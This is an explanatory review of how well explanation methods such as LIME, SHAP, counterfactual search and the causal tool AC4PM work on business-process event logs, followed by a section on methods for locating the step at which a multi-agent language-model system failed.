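In an early comparison, SHAP looked much more stable than LIME. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, explained predictions from three event logs ten times each and compared the ten most important features. SHAP's stability score was 1.00, the maximum, throughout. On a loan log with a separate model for each trace length, LIME scored 0.57 when the models used counts and 0.24 when they used positions. The position encoding had up to 1,654 features, too many for LIME's random samples to cover well.

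SHAP's advantage in faithfulness was much smaller. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability moved, which was typically between a quarter and a half of its original value. SHAP usually did better than LIME, but it is hard to say how good either was without a comparison against randomly chosen features.

The newer tests by Yaacov and colleagues, published in August 2026 to evaluate their own tool, AC4PM, show that SHAP is not always stable. They explained ten correctly predicted traces from each dataset ten times and measured how similar the resulting explanations were, with 1 as a perfect score. These results are for the neural network:

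| Datasets | LIME's stability | SHAP's stability |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 26 activities | 0.54 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Three municipal datasets with over 300 activities | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| Twelve others | 0.28 to 0.85 | out of memory |

LIME's lead in stability on the municipal datasets is less impressive than it looks, because its explanations included 76% to 89% of the trace, and two explanations that include most of the trace are bound to be similar. SHAP's explanations included only 11% to 20%. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the explanations.

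LIME generally became less stable as traces grew longer, and the trend was much stronger for the neural network than for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. A bank that changes its model should repeat the stability test, even if it keeps the same event log and explainer.

### When attribution is good enough

Attribution is most dependable on short traces with few activities. On a log of traffic fines with ten activities and an average of eight steps, LIME and SHAP both scored at least 0.89 for stability with either model. Attribution is also a reasonable choice when order hardly affects the output, as with the film reviews, or when the model uses only counts.

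Attribution can be good enough on longer sequences if the aim is to find something to investigate. The high score for age in the fraud model was worth following up, even though the scores varied between runs, because the bank could check it by comparing error rates. Averages over many cases are also less sensitive to random variation than a single explanation.

A bank that wants to know which step to change needs stronger evidence than attribution. It can look for real traces that differ at that step and run the model on them, which at least avoids impossible inputs. To predict how the change would affect the rest of the case, it also needs to know how the process responds.

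## Do counterfactual and causal methods explain event logs better?

Counterfactual and causal methods can remove one source of error in LIME and SHAP by limiting the explainer to traces that the process could produce. There is much less evidence that these methods identify the right steps, because most tests measured whether explanations were short, repeatable or realistic rather than correct.

### Keeping a changed trace possible

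A counterfactual trace is a changed version of a case for which the model predicts a different outcome. A search that ignores the rules of the process can return an impossible trace, such as one in which the bank verifies income without having requested a payslip.

LORELEY avoids such traces by taking whole sequences of activities from the log. Huang, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, adapted it from an earlier explainer for tables, LORE. Both use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters a set of candidates and keeps the best ones. The steps are:

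1. Find cases in the log whose activities are similar to those of the case to explain.
2. Mix these cases, for example by combining the activities of one with the loan amount and credit score of another. The activities always move as a single block, so each sequence comes from a real case.
3. Run the model on the new cases and train a small decision tree to imitate its predictions.
4. Find the branch of the tree that leads to another outcome and has the fewest conditions that the original case fails.

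Huang and colleagues tested LORELEY on 31,509 loan applications to a Dutch financial institution. In one case, the model predicted denial for an applicant with a recorded credit score of 0 who wanted new credit to take over an existing loan. LORELEY found that either a credit score above 323 or a different type of application would lead to approval. It counts how many conditions change and ignores the size of each change, so raising the score from 0 to 324 counts as one change.

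On average, the trees agreed with the model on 97.7% of the synthetic cases held back for testing, while the tree in this example agreed on 93.4%. The counterfactual rule describes the tree rather than the model, so a user should still run the model on the changed case to confirm that the rule holds.

LORELEY's reliance on similar cases also limits what it can find. In this loan process, the number of offers the institution makes strongly affects the outcome. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if a case has only one offer, the search is unlikely to include cases with several. LORELEY can therefore miss explanations that depend on the sequence of steps, which are the most important ones to find in event logs.

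*DiCE4EL* (Hsieh, Moreira and Ouyang, 2021) adapts the counterfactual method DiCE to event logs. It favours traces that resemble the training data and searches from one milestone to the next, where a milestone is an event that largely determines how the case continues. Using milestones makes the search smaller, but someone has to know which events are milestones.

CREATED does not need that knowledge, because it learns from the log how often each activity follows each other activity. Hundogan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *CREATED*, use a genetic algorithm to find traces with a high viability score:

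viability = feasibility + change in prediction + similarity + sparsity

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Similarity and sparsity are both higher for traces that stay close to the original. Feasibility is the probability of the trace, which CREATED calculates by multiplying the probabilities of each transition and of each event's attributes.

This calculation looks back only one step, so it can approve an impossible trace. Suppose half of the bank's cases follow the first sequence below and half follow the second:

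- ⟨receive application, check credit, request payslip, verify income⟩
- ⟨receive application, request payslip, check credit, verify income⟩

"Verify income" follows "check credit" in half of the cases, so CREATED would treat ⟨receive application, check credit, verify income⟩ as possible, although the bank never requested a payslip. If we ignore attributes, this trace's feasibility is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each real trace has a feasibility of only 0.125 because it has one more transition.

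Feasibility also affects viability less as traces get longer. If every transition has a probability of 0.8, a 30-step trace has a feasibility of about 0.0015. Making the trace impossible would barely lower its viability. Hundogan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is very sensitive to length and want to find a better one.

On every dataset, CREATED's traces scored higher on viability than those from random search or real traces picked from the log. This was likely, since CREATED was the only one of these methods that kept improving its traces to raise that score. On three of the four sepsis datasets, the prediction model's published accuracy scores match those of a model that gives every test case the same prediction. It is unclear what a counterfactual could explain about such a model.

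Hundogan and colleagues also compared CREATED with DiCE4EL on a loan application that ended in cancellation. The two methods produced nearly identical traces, both ending with the customer accepting the offer. The explanation is therefore that the application would have succeeded if the customer had accepted, which is true but uninformative. A bank can avoid this by first removing any steps that reveal the outcome.

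*Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) tests another algorithm on nine event logs. It notes that "counterfactual" here refers to a machine-learning model, not a causal one. A counterfactual trace therefore does not show how the original case would have continued if the bank had changed one step.

### Rules about the order of steps

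A written rule can exclude impossible traces that CREATED would only make less likely. Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The bank's rule could be that "verify income" must not happen before "request payslip".

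Software turns the rule into a finite automaton, which reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. This rule needs three states: waiting for the payslip request, satisfied, and violated. A genetic algorithm then changes the trace in one of two ways:

- **aPriori** keeps every activity that the rule mentions in place. It replaces other activities only with ones that the rule does not mention.
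- **Online** allows any replacement that moves the automaton to the same next state as the original activity.

In the trace that began with a credit check, aPriori cannot change "request payslip" or "verify income". Online can replace "verify income", because any activity is allowed once the bank has requested the payslip, but not "request payslip", because only that activity moves the automaton from waiting to satisfied. Both use only activities that occurred at the same position in past cases. Buliga and colleagues prove that if the original trace follows the rules, every changed trace does too.

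They tested the method on one synthetic log of insurance claims and two real loan logs. The table shows averages for the larger loan log, using rules that mention half of the activities. Diversity measures how much the counterfactuals for the same case differ.

| Method | Steps changed | Diversity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 7.11 | 0.61 | 288 |
| Change, check the rules, retry | 2.06 | 0.18 | 566 |
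| Online | 2.16 | 0.19 | 463 |
| aPriori | 1.06 | 0.11 | 261 |

The numbers of changed steps need some caution because they don't match the paper's figures for distance from the original, which it defines as the share of steps changed. The ordinary algorithm's distance of 0.60 would mean at least 12 changes in traces of 20 to 35 steps, but the paper reports 7.11. aPriori still ranks first and the ordinary algorithm last on both measures.

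The ordinary algorithm was rewarded for following the rules but not guaranteed to follow them. On average, 80% to 99% of its traces complied, so the guarantee is most valuable when even a few impossible explanations would be a problem.

It also has a drawback, because a method that is not allowed to change a step cannot show that the step mattered. If the bank writes a rule about payslips and uses aPriori, the explanations can never mention the payslip request. Both versions also replace steps one by one and keep the trace the same length, so neither can recommend skipping or adding a step.

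### Explaining an automaton's decision

Sometimes an automaton makes the decision itself, as when a bank automatically flags cases that break a rule. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) extends logic-based explanations to these decisions, using positions in the trace instead of features. Abductive explanations are again minimal sets, here of positions, that guarantee the decision, and contrastive explanations are minimal sets of positions that could alter the decision if changed.

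Suppose the automaton flags ⟨receive application, verify income, request payslip, check credit⟩. The first two steps guarantee the flag, because the bank verified income before requesting a payslip. Changing either step could prevent the flag, so there are two contrastive explanations. One replaces "verify income" with another activity, which is sensible. The other replaces "receive application" with "request payslip", which is impossible because every case starts with an application. The guarantee covers all sequences of activities, including those the process cannot produce.

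The same method can also score each position by the share of abductive explanations that include it. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the example of an automaton that rejects a 13-move path through a maze. The 11th move appears in five of the eight abductive explanations, so its score is 0.625, which is the highest of any move.

Finding one explanation is fast, but finding all of them can take much longer. The searches that finished took about 20 seconds on average, while about 1,000 maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. To use the method on a neural network, someone would first have to build an automaton that imitates the network, and the guarantee would apply only to the automaton.

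### What would have happened in this case

Qafari and van der Aalst (2021), in *Case Level Counterfactual Reasoning in Process Mining*, explain the process instead of a prediction model. They use structural equations to work out how one case would have gone if somebody had acted differently. In their example, a company took 577 hours to repair a product, and the manager wants to know how it could have taken less than 500. The equations are:

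- inspection hours = 10 × model number + other factors
- tests = 5 × model number + 3 × team size + other factors
- repair hours = 50 × model number + 5 × tests + other factors

The product had model number 7, a team of 2, 42 tests and 71 hours of inspection. The other factors must therefore have added 1 hour to the inspection, 1 test, and 17 hours to the repair. If we keep these factors the same and increase the team to 3, the number of tests rises to 45 and the repair takes 350 + 225 + 17 = 592 hours, so a larger team would have made the delay worse. Limiting the inspection to 26 tests would have shortened the repair to 497 hours.

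A predictor could easily give worse advice. Long inspections and long repairs occur together because newer models need more of both, so a predictor might recommend a shorter inspection, which, according to the equations, would not change the repair time.

Qafari and van der Aalst generated 1,000 cases from these equations and trained three predictors on them. The most accurate one scored 0.99 on ordinary cases but only 0.77 on counterfactual ones, so a good predictor can do much worse when someone uses it to plan a change. The experiment doesn't show how well Qafari and van der Aalst's own method would work in practice, because they gave it the exact equations that had generated the data. A company would have to estimate the equations or get them from an expert, and assume that no hidden factor affects several of the variables.

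The method also reduces each case to a fixed list of features, such as the number of tests and the length of the inspection, so it can explain the effect of a longer inspection more easily than the effect of reordering two steps.

### AC4PM's search for causes

Yaacov and colleagues designed AC4PM (Actual Causality for Process Monitoring) to find the steps that caused a model's prediction. Its causal model has one variable for each position in the trace and one for the prediction. Each step may depend on all earlier steps and on outside factors, and the prediction depends on the whole trace. The causal explainers for images treat the inputs as independent, which would make little sense for a process in which one step often leads to the next.

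AC4PM does not know the equations that connect the steps, so it compares the trace with many others:

1. Train a simulator on the event log. This is a recurrent network that predicts the next step from the steps so far.
2. Use it to generate 100 traces similar to the one being explained, and add them to the training log.
3. Run the prediction model on all of these traces.
4. For each trace with a different prediction, find its shortest opening section that guarantees the new prediction. An opening guarantees it if every trace in the collection that starts the same way gets that prediction.
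5. List the steps in this opening that differ from the original trace. These form a candidate cause.
6. Reject the candidate if another trace shows that changing only some of these steps is enough.
7. Give each step in a remaining candidate a score of 1 / (1 + the number of steps in the candidate). If a step belongs to several candidates, keep its highest score.

For example, suppose the collection contains these traces:

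| Trace | Prediction |
|---|---|
| receive application, check credit, request payslip, verify income (the original) | refusal |
| receive application, check credit, request payslip, request payslip | refusal |
| receive application, phone applicant, request payslip, verify income | approval |
| receive application, phone applicant, request payslip, request payslip | approval |

The last trace differs from the original at the second and fourth steps, but the search stops after the second step because every trace that starts with "receive application, phone applicant" leads to approval. "Check credit" becomes the only candidate cause and scores 1/2, while the other steps score 0. Stopping early is a good way to ignore later differences that don't matter, including those that only result from the first change.

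AC4PM's scores are not exact degrees of responsibility. AC4PM never holds any step fixed, so its contingency set is empty. A single step that changes the prediction should therefore have a responsibility of 1, but AC4PM gives it 1/2. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which applies similar ideas to machines controlled by software, uses 1 divided by the size of the set. The difference does not affect AC4PM's ranking, because both formulas give lower scores to steps in larger candidates.

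Yaacov and colleagues leave the contingency set empty because holding a later step fixed could create an impossible trace. They prove that their algorithm finds actual causes if it has the true causal model. If it has every possible trace instead, the steps it finds are enough to change the prediction, but some may be unnecessary. With 100 samples and a training log, neither condition holds, so the results are approximations.

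### Does it find the cause of the patient's death?

An empty contingency set could be a serious problem in cases of preemption, such as when the patient's allergic reaction to a blood transfusion killed them before high potassium could. Under the usual definition, the reaction counts as a cause when we hold fixed that high potassium did not kill the patient.

To see what AC4PM would do, suppose its collection contains three traces:

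| Trace | Prediction |
|---|---|
| transfusion, allergic reaction (the original) | death |
| transfusion, high potassium | death |
| transfusion, stable condition | survival |

Only the third trace changes the prediction, and it differs from the original only in the second step. AC4PM therefore gives the allergic reaction a score of 1/2 and correctly identifies it as a cause.

It succeeds because the third trace describes a different patient, who had neither complication. Without the reaction, the original patient would have followed the second trace and died. By using another patient's trace, AC4PM gets the same result as it would by holding high potassium fixed.

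This works only if the collection contains such a patient. Suppose instead that everyone who had a transfusion died and the only survivors received medication. AC4PM would identify the transfusion as the cause and give the allergic reaction a score of 0. The transfusion was a cause, so this answer is correct but incomplete.

The case is harder if the log records the backup cause. Suppose the original trace is ⟨transfusion, high potassium, allergic reaction⟩, and the model predicts death whenever either complication is present. The model predicts survival only if both complications change, so AC4PM gives each a score of 1/3. These scores are a reasonable explanation of the prediction, since either complication would have produced it, but a poor explanation of the death, because only the allergic reaction killed the patient.

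Missing samples could make that result worse. If the collection contained no patient with normal potassium and an allergic reaction, every trace that began with "transfusion, normal potassium" would end in survival. AC4PM would stop there and identify high potassium as the only cause.

### How AC4PM compares with LIME and SHAP

Yaacov and colleagues ran AC4PM in the same repeated tests as LIME and SHAP, on correctly predicted traces from 22 datasets. They measured the stability and size of the explanations and how long the explanations took to produce.

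They measured size with a version of the insertion test. They added steps in order of importance until every trace in the dataset that shared those steps had the same prediction. The size is the fraction of the trace they had to add.

They conclude that AC4PM was generally more stable and more concise. The published tables support this for LIME much better than for SHAP, which ran out of memory on the same 12 datasets with both models. These are the numbers of datasets on which AC4PM did better:

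| Comparison | AC4PM more stable | AC4PM more concise |
|---|---|---|
| With LIME, neural network | 17 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| With LIME, XGBoost | 11 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| With SHAP, neural network | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| With SHAP, XGBoost | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With the neural network, AC4PM was the most stable method on 13 datasets, but SHAP failed to run on 12 of those. SHAP often did better on small logs. On one sepsis dataset, SHAP's stability was 1.00 and its explanations covered 7% of the trace, compared with 0.91 and 22% for AC4PM. AC4PM's main advantage over SHAP is therefore that it runs on large logs. This matters because many real processes produce such logs.

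The stability scores also favour AC4PM because only the 100 simulated traces change between runs, while the training log stays the same. The largest loan log has about 25,000 training traces, so the simulated ones make up about 0.4% of the collection, and AC4PM's stability there was 0.98 or 0.99 with the neural network. On one municipal log with only about 460 training traces, stability fell to 0.72. Yaacov and colleagues also expected more data to make AC4PM more stable.

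The size measure has a similar weakness. On a log with 1,140 traces and 251 activities, AC4PM needed only 2% of the trace, or about three steps in an average case. Three unusual steps might be enough because almost no other trace contains them at the same positions. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that complex processes lead to smaller explanations because specific patterns drive the predictions, but rare combinations of steps could produce the same result. LIME's explanations were larger on that log, at 24%, so not every ranking succeeds with so few steps. A comparison with randomly ranked steps would show how much of AC4PM's success comes from rarity.

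AC4PM was faster than SHAP on every dataset where SHAP finished, but much slower than LIME on long traces. On the log with 251 activities, AC4PM took 571 seconds per explanation with the neural network, while LIME took 29. With XGBoost, AC4PM took 681 seconds and LIME took 41. These times exclude training the simulator.

These measurements don't show whether AC4PM found the right steps, because nobody knew the true causes of the predictions. Yaacov and colleagues plan to test this in future work. They also didn't compare AC4PM with any method for generating counterfactual traces. AC4PM currently uses only the names and order of activities, so for a loan, it could identify a second payslip request as a cause, but not the loan amount or a three-week delay.

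### What would be a fair test?

A fair test needs a process whose equations the researchers know. They could generate a case, change one step, and rerun the rest with the same outside factors, such as the applicant's circumstances and the clerk's habits. If the model's prediction changes, the step made a difference to it. The researchers could check separately whether the real outcome changes, because a step can affect only one of them. Some cases should contain preemption or two sufficient causes, since simple counterfactuals fail on those.

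Every explainer should also use the same realistic traces. AC4PM uses a simulator, while LIME and SHAP alter inputs without regard to the process. If AC4PM did better in such a test, the reason might be its definition of a cause or its better samples. Running LIME on traces from the same simulator would help separate the two. The test should include wrong predictions too, because a bank most needs to understand those.

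Researchers have already built part of what such a test requires. *ProCause* (De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt, 2025) studies methods that recommend actions during a process, such as which interest rate to offer. An event log contains only the results of the actions people took, so ProCause uses models learned from the log to estimate the results of the actions they didn't take. De Moor and colleagues checked these estimates with SimBank, a simulator of a bank's loan process that can generate the true results of any action.

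Researchers trained ProCause on 10,000 simulated cases and used it to evaluate seven policies on 1,000 new ones. For each case and policy, they compared 50 estimated profits with 50 true ones. ProCause generally ranked the policies correctly for decisions about which interest rate to set, but its ranking agreed only weakly with the true one for decisions about when to contact headquarters.

The same problem could affect AC4PM, which also relies on a model learned from a log. A learned simulator can produce realistic traces and still be wrong about what follows when a step happens earlier or later. De Moor and colleagues also tested ProCause on two real loan logs, but there they could only check whether its results looked like the recorded ones, which gives little evidence about the effects of actions that nobody took.

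SimBank would need some changes before it could test explanations. De Moor and colleagues generated the 50 outcomes with different random numbers, which shows the range of results an action could have. To find the cause of one particular outcome, a researcher would have to use the same random numbers before and after changing the action. They would also need more than one simulated process, because a simulator can happen to suit one method. De Moor and colleagues know of no other simulator designed for this kind of research.

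## Can these methods find the step at which a language-model agent went wrong?

At each step, a language-model agent writes a message or calls a tool, such as a calculator or a web browser, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Some systems split the work among several agents. The record of one run is a trace, like a case in a business-process log. Finding the step that made the run fail means finding an actual cause of the failure.

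Suppose a bank uses such a system for an applicant with savings of 4 and an income of 55, which is just enough for approval:

1. A planner agent asks for the applicant's income.
2. A reader agent opens the payslip and reports 45.
3. A checker agent confirms the figure.
4. A tool calculates a score of 65.
5. A writer agent sends a refusal.

In some ways this failure is harder to explain than a classifier's output. The steps are text, so there is no fixed list of values to try in place of the reader's report. The run is also partly random, so the reader might report 55 on a second attempt. But someone can often test a changed step directly by correcting the reader's figure and letting the real agents continue, whereas AC4PM needed a learned simulator to estimate what would follow.

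### Asking a model to read the log

The simplest approach is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, in which agents tried to answer real-world questions. Of these runs, 126 used teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and are much longer, with up to 130 steps.

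The label for each run is its earliest decisive error:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected. The earlier steps are unchanged, and the later steps are adjusted to be correct too. In the loan example, t* is 2, because a report of 55 would have led to approval.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They spent 23 to 31 hours each, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

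Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o. It read the whole log at once, or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are the percentages it got right without knowing the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
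|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent at fault, but on the generated systems every method was worse than chance at identifying the step. The paper's headline step accuracy of 14.2% is the average of the step-by-step results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing.

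### Better models and better-organised logs

Newer models do much better with the same kind of prompt. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave whole logs to Claude Opus 5, which named the right step in 46.4% of the generated runs. In their own method, one model turns the log into a graph showing which later steps reused earlier output. A second model then works backwards from a suspicious step, and blames an earlier step only if it can confirm in the raw log that the error came from there.

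Several rival methods use the language of causation. CDC-MAS, the method in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), combines Shapley values with an algorithm that infers causal links from logs. A2P prompts a model to go through abduction, action and prediction in words. CHIEF arranges the log as a causal graph. The table shows step accuracy without the correct answer, as Bakish and colleagues report it:

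| Method | Model | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 22.4 |
| CDC-MAS | GPT-4o | 36.0 | 18.2 |
| A2P | GPT-4o | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| RAFFLES, a judge with several evaluators | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | 22.4 |
| Adaptive Influence Graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 29.3 |

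The best result on the generated systems is finding the faulty step in 69 of 125 runs, compared with 65 of 126 for RAFFLES, so the lead is small. With Opus 5, using CHIEF's causal graph worked slightly worse than just reading the log.

None of these methods tests its causal claims by rerunning the agents, so the claims rest on a model's guesses about counterfactuals, which may or may not be right. *DCFA* (2026) asks a model whether a later message would plausibly have appeared if an earlier one had been different. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' complaints and has a model judge proposed repairs.

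*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under one set-up, this time supplying the correct answers on Who&When. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, RAFFLES found the right step in 36.2% of the hand-built system's runs (21 of 58). The paper's own method, also called CoLFA, found it in 19 runs but did better than RAFFLES on the generated systems. CoLFA starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content backwards, so the model reads only the linked steps in detail.

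The step at which an agent went wrong is still hard to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best method in the paper found the exact step in 24.1% of them. CoLFA found it in 23.6% of the same runs, and about 36% of its answers were within five steps of the labelled one.

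Part of the problem is that a model settles on a plausible cause before it has read enough. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, repeatedly told a model to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it had not yet examined. On 50 runs with a median of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score for identifying the type of error from 0.471 to 0.608, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was asked only to reconsider, it scored 0.479. GPT-5.5, however, improved just as much when asked only to reconsider as when told to search. On the short Who&When logs, there was little evidence left to find, and further questioning often led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

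### Scoring every step

Other methods give each step a score, as feature attribution does for each feature, and select the step with the most extreme score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calculates a reward for every action and selects the action with the lowest. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, select the step at which the model's internal activations are furthest from those in successful runs.

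On customer-service tasks, that method correctly identified the decisive step in 12% to 53% of failures, depending on the model and the type of customer. A rule that always named the last step was right in 67% to 96% of the same failures. Most of these agents failed by giving up, and under the labelling convention the decisive step was the one where they gave up, usually at the end.

This makes accuracy hard to interpret without a simple rule for comparison. On Who&When's hand-built system, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which beats all three of the original methods of prompting GPT-4o. On the generated systems, the best rule of this kind is right about 16% of the time, so the newer methods clearly use information from the logs.

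### Changing a step and rerunning

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the run as a structural causal model in which the agent's own language model decides what follows from each step. The basic procedure is:

1. Restore what the agent knew before a step, with all earlier actions unchanged.
2. Let the agent decide that step again and continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the run still fails.
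4. Calculate the change from the original outcome, with a confidence interval.

The step with the largest effect is not necessarily the one that went wrong. Redoing the planner's request also gives the reader another chance to read the payslip correctly, so it can correct as many runs as redoing the reader's report. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a significant difference. If the checker almost never catches mistakes, that step is the reader's report.

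This rule cannot divide the blame between two steps that cause a failure only together. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, and the run fails only if both do. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, which cuts the failure rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redoing only the second cuts it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects sum to 1.61, but redoing both steps reduces the failure rate by only 0.91. Shapley values split that 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. Shah's estimates in a synthetic test of this kind were 0.44 and 0.45. All of Shah's tests with known answers used synthetic cases.

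Redoing a step also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the reader always looks at the wrong line of the payslip, every rerun fails and no step seems to matter. Replacing the reader's report with the right figure would reveal the cause. *DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes by editing a step and resuming the run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses changes to single steps to give each step a causal responsibility score.

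Reruns have so far added little to measured accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from systems that researchers can run again. An agent that only read the logs found the right step in 30.3% of the failures. When it could also rerun the system to test possible answers, accuracy rose to 33.3%. Removing the inputs each agent had received and the description of the system had a much larger effect, lowering step accuracy to 17%. However, experts decided which steps were right, so a correct answer from a rerun would be marked wrong if it contradicted theirs.

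### Resampling sentences of written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a single sentence can change the result. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this for each sentence as follows:

1. Stop just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
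3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

importance = D_KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. If a sentence raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 80% and all the wrong answers were the same, its importance would be 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

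One study examined 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, all written by one 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea affected the final answer more than those that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. It misses the effect of a plan that leads to the right answer only after several more steps. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first, in its 13th sentence. That sentence greatly raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, but forcing an answer at that point did not show this.

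Attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text, gave partly similar results. Some parts of the network concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, reconsiderations and checks. But for individual sentences, this attention correlated with the measured effect on later sentences at only 0.22. Blocking attention to a sentence and measuring the change in later text gave results that correlated with those from resampling at 0.20, or at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial for such noisy measures, but they are too weak for attention to replace resampling. Blocking attention also makes the network process text in a way it never did in training.

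None of these measurements used gradients. A gradient computed on the finished text holds the later sentences fixed, so it cannot show that a plan caused the model to write the calculation that followed.

### The cost and reliability of reruns

The average solution in that study had 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each requires 14,400. Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, and redoing each step 20 times would take 3,120 partial runs. By comparison, CoLFA uses about 22,000 tokens to read one of these logs. A sensible approach is therefore to have a model propose a few suspicious steps, then rerun only those.

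Some steps, such as issuing a refund, are unsafe to repeat in every test, so Shah uses simulated tools. The system must also be able to save its state and resume from it, and *DoVer* reports that adding this to existing systems took considerable engineering effort.

Reruns also vary by chance. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because their calculations depend on how many requests the computer handles together. If an agent succeeds in 30% of fresh attempts, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. The test needs to compare many reruns with the correction to many without it.

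Reruns from a saved state can agree with each other and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, and the test did not involve a language model, so the effect on real attributions is unknown.

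A rerun must also restore the earlier state of the outside world. For example, correcting the reader's message in the log does not undo a refusal letter that the writer has already sent.

### When several steps could be the right answer

Three definitions in use each pick a different decisive step in the loan failure. Who&When picks the reader's mistake because it came first. TraceElephant picks the checker's step because the mistake was still recoverable until the checker, which was responsible for catching it, failed to do so. Naagarajan and Streif look for the action that made success impossible, which is the writer's refusal if nobody can withdraw it. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 customer-service failures.

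A run can also contain two mistakes that are each enough to cause failure. Suppose another agent had misreported the applicant's savings as 2 instead of 4. If the other mistake recurs in each rerun, correcting only the income gives a score of 55 + 10 = 65 and correcting only the savings gives 45 + 20 = 65, so the bank refuses either way. Who&When avoids this case of overdetermination by assuming that the later steps are correct, so it attributes the failure to whichever mistake came first. Shapley values would split the blame equally if both agents would normally report the right figures. Multiple mistakes are common. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent runs, 81% of the runs contained more than one labelled error.

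Experts also disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge every step of 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper concludes that models score badly because benchmarks accept only one answer, not because models lack the ability.

This is probably only part of the explanation. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, agreement on which step went wrong was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When logs omit information needed for a reliable answer. Both problems limit the score a method can reach, but neither accounts for all the errors of a method that finds a third of the labelled steps.

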